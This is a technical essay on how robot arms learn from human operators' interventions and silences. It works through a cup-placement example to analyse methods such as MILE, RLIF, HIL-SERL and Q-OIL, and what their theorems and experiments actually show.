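| A | 10 | −5 | 0.0000003 |
| B | 8 | −3 | 0.0013 |
| C | 6 | −1 | 0.16 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 0.84 |
| E | 0 | 5 | 0.9999997 |

Suppose the robot has found a new way of placing the cup that could be worth either 10 or 6. The robot tries it 20 times, and the operator never steps in. This was almost certain to happen if the value is 10, but had a probability of only 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, if the value is 6. The silence therefore multiplies the odds in favor of 10 by about 32, so if the odds were even at the start, the probability that the value is 10 is now 97%.

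If the alternative is 8 instead of 6, the same 20 silences multiply the odds by only 1.03, and reaching a factor of 32 would take about 2,600 silent trials in a row. The operator interrupts a behavior worth 6 about once in six attempts, so 20 silences in a row would be unusual, but they would be expected for a behavior worth 8, which the operator interrupts only about once in 740 attempts.

These factors depend heavily on the assumed rule. In the table, noise means the standard deviation of the random part, and the Boltzmann operator is the one with the off switch and β = 1.

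| Intervention rule | Odds of 10 rather than 6 multiply by | Odds of 10 rather than 8 multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp threshold at 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sharp threshold, but with a constant 5% chance of stopping acceptable behavior | 1 | 1 |
| Probit, noise 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.00 |
| Probit, noise 1 | 32 | 1.03 |
| Probit, noise 2 | 1,400 | 3.5 |
| Boltzmann | 460 | 2.3 |

An operator with a constant error rate is also noisy, but her errors don't help rank acceptable behaviors. She is 95% likely to stay silent after a behavior worth 10 and equally likely after one worth 6, so her silence doesn't show which is better. The simulated operators in RLIF, a reinforcement learning method that penalizes interventions, follow this kind of rule. Silence can rank acceptable behaviors only if errors become rarer as the behavior gets better.

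A noisier operator teaches the robot more, and the same thing happens with comparisons. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) recounts a result for people who compare two trajectories according to the Boltzmann model. A learner can reconstruct how much every trajectory is worth, up to a constant added to all of them, from how often these people choose each one. With β = 1, such a person prefers a behavior worth 10 to one worth 6 in 98% of cases, and one worth 8 to one worth 6 in 88%. Someone who never erred would choose the better behavior every time in both comparisons, which would reveal only the order. The benefit of noise has a limit, because an operator with enormous noise would stay silent about half the time whatever the robot did.

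With enough attempts, the robot can rank behaviors by how often the operator interrupts them, even if it doesn't know the exact shape of the noise, as long as she interrupts worse behaviors more often. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, show something similar for people who rank items or name their favorite. For a broad family of noise distributions, their algorithms need only an upper limit on the variance. But when people name only their favorite, the number of answers required depends on how often they choose the least popular item. Learning from silence has a similar weakness because it relies on rare interruptions. At noise 1, the operator would interrupt A about once in 3.5 million attempts.

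### How MILE learns from silence

Korkmaz and Bıyık don't give the robot the values in advance. They train two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for the operator's *mental model*, meaning what she expects the robot to do. During training, the policy network also stands in for the operator's own behavior. MILE assumes that she chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), which implies

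Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π(a | s) − ln π(a′ | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that she would choose a in situation s. Differences in value thus become differences between logarithms of probabilities, and the method needs no reward function.

For robot arms, training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

J = λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂, with λ = 0.5

J₁ is large when the model wrongly predicts whether the operator steps in, and reducing it adjusts both networks. J₂ is large when the policy gives her corrections a low probability, and reducing it adjusts only the policy. After training, the robot keeps the policy and discards the mental model.

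A silent step adds −ln(1 − p) to J₁, where p is the predicted probability of an intervention. With the cup values, this is 0.17 for C, 0.0014 for B and almost zero for A. Unlike EIL, MILE keeps pushing the estimated value of an uninterrupted behavior upward, but about 65 times more weakly for B than for C. Because silence pushes all three values upward, the robot learns that C is worse mainly from the one attempt in six that the operator interrupts.

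MILE treats the action an operator takes most often as the one she values most, which causes errors when she lacks the skill to do what she prefers. The cup operator prefers A but always does B because she can't manage A. MILE therefore learns from her corrections to rank B above A, and her silence about A is far too weak to reverse this.

### MILE's results

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. MILE trained for one round, on 5 episodes for the lander and 15 for each arm task. The other methods trained until they had received the same number of interventions. MILE had the best result on every task, though HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius tied with it on the lander and RLIF tied with it on the peg.

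In a longer test on the drawer and peg tasks, with 20 rounds of one episode each, MILE matched the simulated expert's success rate within 10 rounds and then exceeded it. Most of the other methods did not reach the expert's rate. The simulated expert stepped in according to MILE's own rule, so these tests don't show that people follow that rule.

A test with a real robot arm and a human operator is more convincing on this point. The arm had to put an eight-sided block through a tightly fitting hole. Korkmaz and Bıyık trained the initial policy on 120 demonstrations, but it couldn't complete the task. After four rounds, with 12 trajectories containing interventions, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods they compared it with hardly improved.

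Ten other people then supervised the same task. They first watched three attempts by the initial policy so they would know what to expect. In one experiment they supervised five attempts before the robot retrained, and in the other, two attempts in each of five rounds. They stepped in at roughly 30% to 40% of the time steps, and nobody told them how often to intervene. MILE predicted their interventions better than a neural network without the probit rule, and better than always predicting silence, which would be right 60% to 70% of the time. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

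These results support the rule as a rough description of when people take over, but they provide little evidence about whether MILE can rank acceptable behaviors. Korkmaz and Bıyık scored every task except the lander by success alone. A model can also predict most interventions correctly even if it can't predict how often an operator would interrupt B, because almost all interventions happen near or below the threshold.

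Korkmaz and Bıyık set the burden c and the size of the noise by hand for each task, rather than getting them from the operators. In the simulations, they tuned c to keep the share of interventions below 30%. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the probability that the modeled operator steps in when she expects no improvement from it.

| Task | c | Noise | Intervention without expected improvement |
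|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | 3 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Button | 150 | 200 | 23% |
| Drawer | 60 | 75 | 21% |
| Peg | 75 | 175 | 33% |
| Real arm | 70 | 100 | 24% |

The numbers are so large because they refer to log-probabilities, whose scale differs from one policy to another. Korkmaz and Bıyık chose the noise to keep the predicted probabilities from clustering near 0 and 1, which makes sense for training a network. But with that noise, the model for the real arm predicts that a person will take over about a quarter of the time when she has nothing to gain. A robot using this model will infer a lot from her silence, and far too much if she actually takes over in only one of 740 such cases, as in the cup example.

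### What different thresholds add

Even operators with perfectly sharp thresholds can reveal an order if their thresholds differ. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser studied this for people who rate items with a yes or a no in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025). In their model, each item has a score, and each user says yes when the score is above her own threshold. All users agree on which items are better and differ only in how strict they are.

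The first user divides the items into two bins, and each new user may split a bin further. Two items remain in the same bin until someone's threshold falls between their scores. Operators who let a behavior pass or interrupt it are giving the same kind of rating. In the cup example, three operators who all do B themselves but find stepping in more or less of a burden would divide the behaviors like this:

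| Burden of stepping in | Threshold | Lets pass | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | A, B | C, D, E |
| 3 | 5 | A, B, C | D, E |
| 5 | 3 | A, B, C, D | E |

Together, they show that A and B are better than C, which is better than D, which is better than E. A single operator could provide the same information if the burden changed between sessions, for instance if the controller were sometimes in her hand and sometimes across the room.

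Ranking more than a few behaviors this way takes many users. Villemaud and colleagues prove that the number of users needed for an almost perfect ranking of n items grows with n², while the number of direct comparisons needed grows only with n log n. Ignoring constant factors, 100 items would take about 10,000 users or several hundred comparisons. Most new users add no information because their thresholds fall between the same two scores as an earlier user's. A perfect ranking takes an infinite number of users on average, since two scores can be arbitrarily close together.

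The robot doesn't need to be told anyone's threshold if it has data from enough operators. If the three operators above each supervise the same number of attempts at each behavior, A and B go uninterrupted in every attempt, C in two thirds, D in one third and E in none. This works only if strictness is unrelated to what the robot does. If the lenient operator supervises most attempts at C, or if people become stricter as the robot improves, the shares no longer reflect the values alone. Engineers could avoid the first problem by assigning operators at random.

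Operators may also disagree about what good behavior is. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, novices relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping or making no progress. One experienced participant gave the robot time to explore alone, then stepped in because it was navigating inefficiently. The novices might prefer a slow but steady robot to a fast one that briefly gets stuck, while that participant might prefer the fast one. They would then have different rankings, not just different thresholds on the same ranking, and pooling their silence could produce an order that neither holds.

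### Nothing above the operator's own level

None of the three cup operators separates A from B, and adding more operators like them wouldn't help. Their threshold is

τ = Q(own behavior) − c

If stepping in is never rewarding in itself, c is zero or more, so τ can't be higher than the value of the operator's own behavior. Any two robot behaviors at least as good as hers meet that threshold whatever the burden, so she is silent about both.

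In the analysis by Villemaud and colleagues, the expected ranking error depends on how well users' thresholds cover the range of item scores. Their formula for this error becomes infinite when some items have scores in a region where no threshold can fall, as A and B do.

A more skilled operator stops some behaviors that a less skilled one would tolerate. If she can do A herself and loses 1 by stepping in, her threshold is 9, so she stops B and lets A pass. But she can't rank two behaviors that are both better than A. A group of operators who agree about values therefore can't rank behaviors that are all better than what its best operator can do. Paying people to take over would make c negative and raise their thresholds above their own level, but they would then interrupt good behavior to replace it with something no better.

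MILE's rule overcomes this limit only because it includes noise. Adding noise to the operator's decision is mathematically the same as letting her threshold vary. At noise 1, the cup operator's threshold averages 5 but is above 8 0.13% of the time. She would then stop the robot even though she couldn't do any better herself. The factor of 1.03 in favor of 10 over 8 comes entirely from those occasions. If real operators never do this, or do it by accident and equally often for A and B, the factor is 1.

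### Which assumptions can be checked?

Researchers can check some parts of an intervention rule separately. They could show an operator the same recorded movement several times, mixed in with others, and count how consistently she stops it, which would measure the noise near her threshold. They could move the controls closer or farther away to see whether the burden of intervening matters as the rule predicts. They could also pause the robot and ask her what she thinks it will do next. MILE assumes that her mental model is accurate, which Korkmaz and Bıyık list as a limitation.

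Inferring everything from a recording of interventions and silences is much harder. With σ for the size of the noise, the probit rule for a behavior x is

P(operator intervenes) = Φ((Q(own) − Q(x) − c) / σ)

Doubling all the values, along with c and σ, leaves every probability the same. Strong preferences with a lot of noise therefore fit the recording as well as weak preferences with little noise. This doesn't affect the order of the behaviors, but it matters if the robot has to weigh a smoother movement against something the values don't include, such as wear on its joints. MILE fixes the scale through its assumption about how the operator chooses her own actions. If her corrections vary because her hand is unsteady, MILE will underestimate the strength of her preferences.

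Raising Q(own) and c by the same amount also changes nothing. An operator who values her own way at 8 and has a c of 3 intervenes exactly as often as one who values hers at 10 and has a c of 5. So the robot can't tell from interventions alone whether A is better than what the operator would have done. It could resolve this by repeating her own method and counting how often she interrupts, because the two values then cancel and the interruption rate depends only on c/σ. In the cup example, the robot would wait about 740 attempts for a single interruption.

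A recording without any interruptions is even less informative. It could come from an excellent robot with a strict operator or from a mediocre robot with an operator who finds stepping in very burdensome. Korkmaz and Bıyık avoid this ambiguity by fixing c in advance, but any error in c then becomes an error in the robot's estimate of its own behavior.

Ranking depends most on the assumption that interventions keep getting rarer as acceptable behavior improves. There is little human evidence for this. In the recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people responded to stalled progress rather than to the value of single actions, which MILE's rule uses. The progress rule treats all behaviors that make enough progress the same, but people may well intervene gradually less often as progress gets faster. The recordings include an estimate of progress at every step, so researchers could check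 whether people interrupted fast progress less often than merely sufficient progress.

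## Can a robot trained on interventions exceed what its operator tolerates?

Even if silence can't show that A is better than C, a robot might still end up doing A. The operator's skill, judgment or tolerance could prevent this. Her *skill* is how well she does the task herself, which is 8 in the cup example because she does B. Her *judgment* is how well she can tell good behavior from bad, including behavior she couldn't produce. Her *tolerance* is how far the robot can fall short before she steps in, and it puts her threshold at 5.

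People often judge better than they perform. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes right before a collision. She correctly senses danger, but a car that copied her would learn to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the danger earlier. Operators of robot arms have a similar problem. In the recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues, finishing the task after an average corrective action would take 3.2 times as many steps as after the best available action, compared with 1.9 times for actions in complete demonstrations.

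A robot that only imitates corrections can't get far beyond the operator's skill. If it learns from her decisions to step in, her judgment and tolerance matter more. If she wrongly believes that A, the robot's best behavior, will break the cup, she will stop the robot and it will give up A. The robot also has no reason to give up C if she tolerates it.

### How RLIF works

In reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (RLIF), the step before the operator takes over gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The robot never receives a score for the task itself. Luo and colleagues train it on the whole recording, including the silence and the corrections. Only the rewards are new; the algorithm is an existing off-policy one, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose.

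RLIF treats corrections as additional experience. When the operator does B, its steps earn a reward of 0, as C's steps do when nobody stops the robot. EIL and MILE would both count the correction in favor of ranking B above A, but RLIF doesn't, so the robot is still free to do A.

Reinforcement learning also carries the penalty back to earlier steps. With a discount γ of 0.99, a penalty of 1 that is certain to come 15 steps later lowers the value of the current action by 0.86. Users don't have to decide in advance how many steps before a takeover were bad, as they do with EIL and Sirius. A car at the fork described earlier would learn to go right, because going left always ends in a takeover. But the algorithm needs enough data to work out which steps led to the takeover.

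For their simulations, Luo and colleagues use this intervention rule:

P(operator intervenes) = β if Q_ref(s, operator's action) > Q_ref(s, robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

The operator compares the robot's action with the one she would take herself. She values both using Q_ref, which assumes that a *reference policy* handles everything after the current action. This policy represents her judgment and may be much better than her own actions. The margin δ is her tolerance, and β is about 0.95, so she overlooks about 5% of the steps she should stop and interrupts about 5% of those she shouldn't. With δ = 3 and no such errors, this is the cup operator's rule.

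Luo and colleagues first tried the method in a 6-by-6 grid, where a robot had to follow a particular route from one corner to the other. They could calculate the values exactly, and the robot learned the route from interventions alone. Since only that route was acceptable, avoiding interventions was the same as doing the task well.

### What the theorem promises

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the robot can fall short of the best possible policy:

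V* − V_robot ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

Each V is the average total reward a policy would earn on the real task from its usual starting situations, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ.

| Symbol | Meaning | Cup example |
|---|---|---|
| V* | value of the best possible policy | 10 |
| V_robot | value of a robot that avoids interventions as well as possible | unknown |
| V_exp | value of the way the operator acts | 8 |
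| V_ref | value of the reference policy she judges by | 8 or 10 |
| δ | margin by which an action may fall short before she is likely to intervene | 3 |
| ε | share of steps at which the robot acts differently from the operator or from the reference policy, whichever is larger | 1 |
| γ | discount for each step into the future | 0 |

Placing the cup is a single choice, so γ is 0. Setting ε to 1 covers the worst case, in which the robot always acts differently from the operator or the reference policy.

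If the operator judges by her own B, V_ref and V_exp are both 8. The shortfall is then at most 2 + 3 = 5, so the theorem guarantees a value of at least 5. If she judges by A, V_ref is 10 and the shortfall is at most 0 + 3 = 3, so the guaranteed value rises to 7. Even with perfect judgment, the robot can still fall short by the 3 that she tolerates.

In a longer task, the robot may lose up to the margin δ at every step. Luo and colleagues used a discount γ of 0.99 in their experiments and a margin of about 3% of the value. Dividing by 1 − γ multiplies that margin by 100. A robot that makes continuous movements almost never matches the operator's action exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the permitted shortfall is about three times the value. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in those experiments, although the robots did well.

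Luo and colleagues also conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but their analysis doesn't show this. They argue that the corresponding limit for DAgger leaves out V_ref and so can't be smaller than RLIF's, but a smaller upper limit on the shortfall doesn't imply a smaller shortfall. Their limit for DAgger also describes a policy trained on the intervention reward, which DAgger doesn't use.

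### The stricter rule in the proof

The guarantee of 7 fails for an operator who judges by A, acts by B and follows the rule above. She compares C with her own B, sees a gain of only 2, and stays silent. She therefore never interrupts a robot that always does C, even though its value is 6, below the guaranteed 7.

The proof avoids this problem with a stricter rule, given in the appendix, under which the operator also intervenes when the *reference policy's* action beats the robot's by more than δ. C falls short of A by 4, so she stops it and only A and B remain. The guarantee is now correct, but it is higher because she tolerates less, with a threshold of 7 instead of 5. She also has to interrupt C to do B, although the gain of 2 isn't worth the burden of 3. She might do that to teach the robot, but not if she only wanted the cup put away. Under the rule in the main text, the guarantee for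 the cup is 8 − 3 = 5, however well she judges.

Even the stricter rule can't guarantee more than the operator's own skill. Luo and colleagues assume she wouldn't interrupt a robot that acts exactly as she does. A guarantee that covers every robot she leaves alone must therefore cover one that always does B, as she does, so it can't be higher than 8, though a particular robot may do better.

The proof goes too far in claiming that the values of the robot and the reference policy differ by at most δε/(1 − γ) in either direction. That would limit how far a robot could surpass its operator, but the operator steps in only when the robot is worse. Suppose she compares the robot's actions with B, and δ is 1. She lets the robot do A, which is worth 2 more than B, twice the supposed maximum. The rule limits only how much worse the robot can be. The robot loses at most δ at each step where it departs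 from the reference policy, and these losses add up to at most δε/(1 − γ). The theorem needs only this limit on losses, so it still holds, at least under the stricter rule.

To show that the limit can't be lowered, Luo and colleagues construct an example with two actions worth 1 and 0. Suppose the reference policy takes the good action with probability 0.8, and the operator's margin is 0.3. She leaves the robot alone if it takes the good action with probability at least 0.5. At 0.5, its shortfall in a single round is 0.5, which equals the theorem's limit of 0.2 + 0.3. The appendix adds the margin to the reference policy's probability instead of subtracting it, which would give an impossible 1.1 here, but the example works once the sign is corrected. The operator's silence doesn't distinguish a robot that takes the good action half the time from one that always takes it.

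### Weak operators, strong robots

Luo and colleagues tested three simulated robots: a hand that turns a pen, a two-legged robot that walks and a one-legged robot that hops. They trained operators of different skill, and in some runs made them intervene at random times. A score of 100 means a very good policy, and on the pen task the score is the success rate.

| Task | Operator's own score | RLIF, interventions based on value | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
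|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

A robot trained with RLIF can become more skilled than its operator. With the weakest operators, the walker and hopper scored over 100, and the hand turned the pen correctly in 64% of attempts, while its operator did so in about 10%.

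It is less clear how much of this the robots learned from the interventions. Under the stated rule, an operator who scores 15 on the hopper would interrupt an exact copy of her own policy only by accident, so the intervention reward does not favor a policy that scores 108 over hers. Something else must have favored the better policy, most likely the 10 to 50 recordings from expert datasets that each run started with, all with a reward of 0. Plain behavior cloning scored 54 on the pen, 44 on the walker and 65 on the hopper. The recordings may have supplied the good actions while the interventions steered the robot away from bad ones.

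The runs with random interventions help to separate these influences. The penalty always falls on a step the robot chose, so even a randomly timed intervention favors the operator's actions over the robot's. On the walker, robots trained this way scored 107, 76 and 19, close to their operators' own 110, 70 and 20, although the robots' last two scores varied greatly between runs. When the weakest operator intervened based on value, her robot scored 103 instead of 19, a difference due to her timing, since her skill was the same. On the hopper, robots trained with random timing also surpassed the two weaker operators, so the initial recordings probably mattered more there.

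Luo and colleagues also varied the operator's judgment on the walker by giving her worse reference policies.

| Operator's own score | Judges by a policy scoring 10 | Judges by a policy scoring 60 | Judges by a policy scoring 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| 70 | 39 | 71 | 100 |
| 20 | 34 | 67 | 103 |

The paper labels the middle row 40 here, but that row includes a result that the main comparison gives for the operator who scores 70. In the bottom row, the robot's score rises from 34 to 103 as the operator's judgment improves, although the operator is no more skilled. The scores in the last column are nearly the same for all three operators, so the operators' judgment limited these robots far more than their skill did.

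The simulations did not test tolerance, because all of these operators were strict. Luo and colleagues replaced the fixed margin with a relative one, so the operator was likely to step in when the value of the robot's action fell below about 97% of the value of her own. In a task that gives a reward only at the end, with a discount of 0.99, an action must add about three steps to fall below this threshold. For the cup, 97% of 8 is 7.76, so the operator would stop C and allow only A and B. The simulations show that a robot can surpass its operator's skill, but they offer little evidence about what happens when she allows C.

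A human operator also supervised a real robot arm, taking over by touching a 3D mouse when the robot seemed to be doing poorly. In one task, the arm had to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters. In the other, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. Each task began with five imperfect demonstrations. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the arm inserted the peg in all 20 test attempts. After seven rounds, it unfolded the cloth in 95% of attempts. These success rates show that RLIF can work with a real person's timing, but not whether the arm became better than the operator required.

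### Why learning stops when interventions stop

Suppose the cup robot has learned to avoid D and E. A, B and C all earn 0, the highest possible score, so the robot does equally well by always doing A or always doing C. Which of the three it ends up doing depends on how the algorithm treats ties. The following table starts from the same mediocre policy as before, which did A, B and C in 5%, 15% and 40% of its attempts.

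| How the algorithm treats the tie | A | B | C | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the initial proportions | 8% | 25% | 67% | 6.8 |
| Varies its behavior as much as possible | 33% | 33% | 33% | 8.0 |
| Sticks with the first way nobody stops | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% | 10, 8 or 6 |

The differences in the last column don't depend on what the operator prefers, and an algorithm can even favor the worse behavior. The most basic policy-gradient method reinforces an action in proportion to how often the robot already takes it. The robot does C eight times as often as A, so while it is still learning to avoid D and E, this method initially strengthens C eight times as much as A.

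A more tolerant operator leaves more policies tied, since any robot that satisfies a strict operator also satisfies a lax one. A lemma in the appendix by Luo and colleagues states that the largest difference between tied policies shrinks as δ grows. But the proof correctly shows that the set of tied policies expands, so the largest difference cannot shrink.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* proves that if the best and worst of the tied policies differ in value by at most some amount, any choice among them comes within that amount of the best. With a strict enough operator, this gap is small and avoiding interventions is nearly the same as doing the task well, but the cup robot may still lose up to 4.

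An operator's accidental interventions can break a tie between behaviors she tolerates. If she interrupts 5% of acceptable steps, the robot receives an average of 2.5 penalties for a placement of 50 steps and 5 for one of 100 steps. A robot that can end the attempt by finishing early therefore has a reason to hurry. This helps if faster placements are better, but it would also favor a fast placement that bumps the neighboring plate over a slow, careful one.

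### Tests with tolerant operators

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* also varies tolerance directly. Its simulated supervisor stops the robot when the robot's action is worth less than the best action by more than a tolerance B, set to 1, 3 or 5 in the moon-landing task. The robot gets no corrections. The paper's own version of RLIF did well with strict supervisors and got worse as they became more tolerant.

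In a running task, the RLIF robot bounced up and down while moving forward slowly. This is roughly what C looks like in a runner, a clumsy gait that avoids being stopped. The lander also behaved quite differently across separate training runs with the same supervisor, as one would expect if the supervisor's silence does not determine which behavior the lander learns.

The paper's method, RIFT (residual intervention fine-tuning), also penalizes the robot for departing from its initial policy. With this penalty, the robot ran faster and more efficiently, but the improvement depends on what the initial policy already contains. RIFT hardly changed the success rate of an initial policy that was trained only to avoid interventions and succeeded in nearly half of its attempts.

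Tolerance affects training differently from inattention. If a supervisor overlooks 80% of the bad steps, the average penalty shrinks from 1 to 0.2 but still applies to the same behavior. A tolerant supervisor never penalizes C, so more data can in principle compensate for missed interventions but not for tolerance. The success rate of the paper's version of RLIF fell from 66% to 31% when the supervisor missed 80% of bad steps, though the results at other miss rates went up and down.

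Late interventions lowered the success rate more. It was 62% without a delay, between 27% and 46% with a delay of 4 to 20 steps, and 1% with a delay of 32 steps. RIFT's success rate stayed at 99% or above throughout. A late penalty may fall on a good step, so the algorithm has to trace the problem back to its cause.

### Tests with people

Real operators are late by varying amounts. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures five times each and asked them to mark when they would intervene. More than half of the marked times differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The peg-insertion robot runs at ten commands a second, so a third of a second is enough to move the penalty by three steps.

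Zhang and colleagues developed a method that learns the range of possible outcomes for each action, instead of a single average, and favors actions whose worst outcomes are mildest. In simulated tasks, people decided when to intervene and a trained policy supplied the corrections. The new method outperformed RLIF on the two harder tasks. On a real arm, RLIF did poorly at inserting a USB plug. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to interventions that were delayed or inaccurate because parts of the scene were hidden and the insertion had to be precise. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, report a perfect score for their peg task.

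These experiments can't show what a robot learns from silence alone. The robot also received a reward of 10 for completing the task. And people could intervene only 5 to 15 times per simulated attempt, so an operator's silence no longer reflected a judgment once she had used up her interventions.

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that RLIF failed to learn two simulated tasks when four people supervised it. The robot had only 8,000 steps for one task and 12,000 for the other, and another reinforcement learning method also failed, so the training may have been too short. The result still suggests that the success Luo and colleagues had with simulated operators doesn't carry over easily to people. Their simulated operators react to single poor actions, whereas the people in this study reacted to stalled progress. Penalizing the last step of a stall may penalize an action that was no worse than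 the dozens before it.

Some recent robots became faster than the people who trained them. The robots trained by Zhang and colleagues picked up a spoon and inserted a USB plug in fewer steps than the human demonstrations took, but their reward included a penalty of 0.05 per step, which directly encouraged speed. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* provides further evidence that an operator's skill does not limit the robot's. It describes a robot that inserted a USB plug and closed a trash bin faster than its operators. In one task the robot reached a stable success rate of 100% after an hour, while HG-DAgger's fell to 40% as imperfect corrections accumulated.

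### When the operator raises her standard

A robot that has stopped receiving interventions can start learning again if its operator becomes stricter. Suppose the cup robot does A, B and C equally often, and the operator stops tolerating the bumped plate. Her threshold rises to 7, so C starts to earn −1 and the robot learns to avoid it. If it then does A and B equally often, its mean value rises from 8 to 9.

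People may raise their standards like this without being asked, as the study of robot competence hinted. AdapMen does it deliberately.

To get the robot from B to A, the operator has to stop a placement as good as her own, which makes sense only if she is trying to teach it. An emergency stop would work as well as a correction, because RLIF learns from her decision to intervene and not from what she does next. She doesn't need to be able to do A herself, but she has to know that a better placement than hers is possible and be willing to keep stopping the robot until it finds one.

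## What other signals separate good behavior from tolerated behavior?

To get the cup robot from B to A, operators would have to keep stopping placements as good as their own, and few would do that. Researchers therefore add other information, such as whether the task succeeded, how long it took, which of two actions a person prefers, or her opinion of what she saw. To separate good behavior from tolerated behavior, this information has to compare two behaviors that the operator would let pass. In the cup example, it has to show that A is better than C.

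### A reward for success

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combine corrections with a success reward in a system called HIL-SERL. For each task, they train a classifier to recognize success. The robot gets a positive reward when it succeeds and zero at every other step. An operator provides 20 to 30 demonstrations, then takes over with a 3D mouse when she sees a need. Her corrections are added to the robot's experience and rewarded by the same rule as its own attempts. Unlike RLIF, HIL-SERL doesn't penalize interventions, so the operator's silence doesn't affect the reward.

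Robots trained with HIL-SERL flipped an object in a pan, fitted a timing belt and whipped a block out of a Jenga tower. Luo and colleagues report near-perfect success on almost all tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, the robots succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation on the same amount of human data, and finished 1.8 times as fast.

Other groups have had mixed results with HIL-SERL. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured its success rates at 98% for pressing a bell, 36% for pushing a ball and 16% for moving a sandbag. It was also the second method that failed to learn under four human supervisors in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, though the training there was short.

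A reward for success alone can't rank A above C, because both put the cup in the rack. D also puts the cup in the rack, but the operator stops it. The success classifier therefore accepts behavior that she doesn't, and adding it to her interventions doesn't help separate the behaviors she allows.

Luo and colleagues describe their objective as maximizing the probability of success, but their formula also includes a discount γ, which makes earlier success worth more. If γ is 0.99, finishing after 60 steps is worth 0.55 and finishing after 100 steps is worth 0.37. This probably helps explain why their robots are fast. It can also make a robot reckless. If a failure ends the attempt, a 60-step placement that works 70% of the time is worth 0.38, slightly more than a 100-step placement that always works.

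### Speed, force and what a reward omits

Engineers can also reward speed directly by subtracting points for every second the task takes. Suppose C is the fastest way of placing the cup because the robot doesn't slow down near the plates. The table uses invented times, a reward of 30 for success and a penalty of 1 per second. The last column also includes a penalty of 4 for bumping a plate.

| Behavior | Value to the operator | Seconds | Success only | Success and speed | Success, speed and bumps |
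|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 30 | 21 | 21 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 30 | 24 | 20 |
| D | 4 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| E | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The speed penalty ranks the behaviors that the operator tolerates, but it puts C first. The last column matches her order only because the bump penalty is large enough. With a bump penalty below 2, C would still come first, and between 2 and 3 it would come second. So whoever writes the reward has to know that bumps matter to the operator and roughly how many seconds she would give up to avoid one.

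Mo and colleagues saw a similar problem with the bell. Their robot had to press it from above because a push from the side could tip it over. When they trained the robot without information about which actions the operator preferred, it hurried to make contact and often moved sideways near the bell.

A penalty on force might have discouraged the robot from pressing the bell in the wrong direction. The arm already measured force and torque, but these were used only as inputs to the policy, not in the reward. Force is only a rough measure of damage, though, because the robot has to push on the bell to ring it. Penalizing all force would also discourage the correct press, so the reward would have to distinguish between directions.

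### A bonus for corrections

Teegavarapu and colleagues developed an algorithm, also called Q-OIL, from their study of operators. It keeps the task reward and adds a bonus b to every step the operator takes herself. The bonus is meant to make the robot explore what she did without forcing it to copy her, since the recordings showed that people's corrections are often poor.

The bonus would spread to earlier steps, as the penalty does in RLIF. Suppose the bonus b is 0.5 per step, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the robot has learned to follow a 20-step correction. The discounted bonuses add up to about 9, so a mistake that leads to the correction could appear to be worth nine successes with a reward of 1 each, and the robot would learn to make it.

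Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, and training moves each one toward its own target:

Task critic: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Optimistic critic: r + b (if the operator acted) + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the policy would take there. Both targets use the task critic's estimate of future value, which never includes a bonus. The bonus therefore raises the value of the operator's own step but not the value of earlier steps. The policy favors actions to which the optimistic critic assigns high values, and it also imitates the corrections with a small weight of about 0.1.

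In simulation, with the progress rule as operator, Q-OIL reached higher success rates than the comparison methods, with less practice. Without the second critic, performance fell as the bonus grew, but with both critics, success was about the same for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. On a real arm that put a pen in a bowl, opened a shirt button and inserted a peg, Q-OIL's success rate was 10% to 50% higher than the other methods'. It also needed almost 30% less human effort and had about 90% more successes per 1,000 steps. One person supervised all of these runs.

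The experiment with two-armed robots tested the bonus most clearly, because it compared Q-OIL with a version that set b to zero. With the bonus, the robot picked up a bottle and put it in a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts. Without it, the robot never succeeded. The robot also poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten attempts with the bonus and three of ten without it. The difference on the coffee task could be due to chance, but the difference on the bottle task almost certainly isn't.

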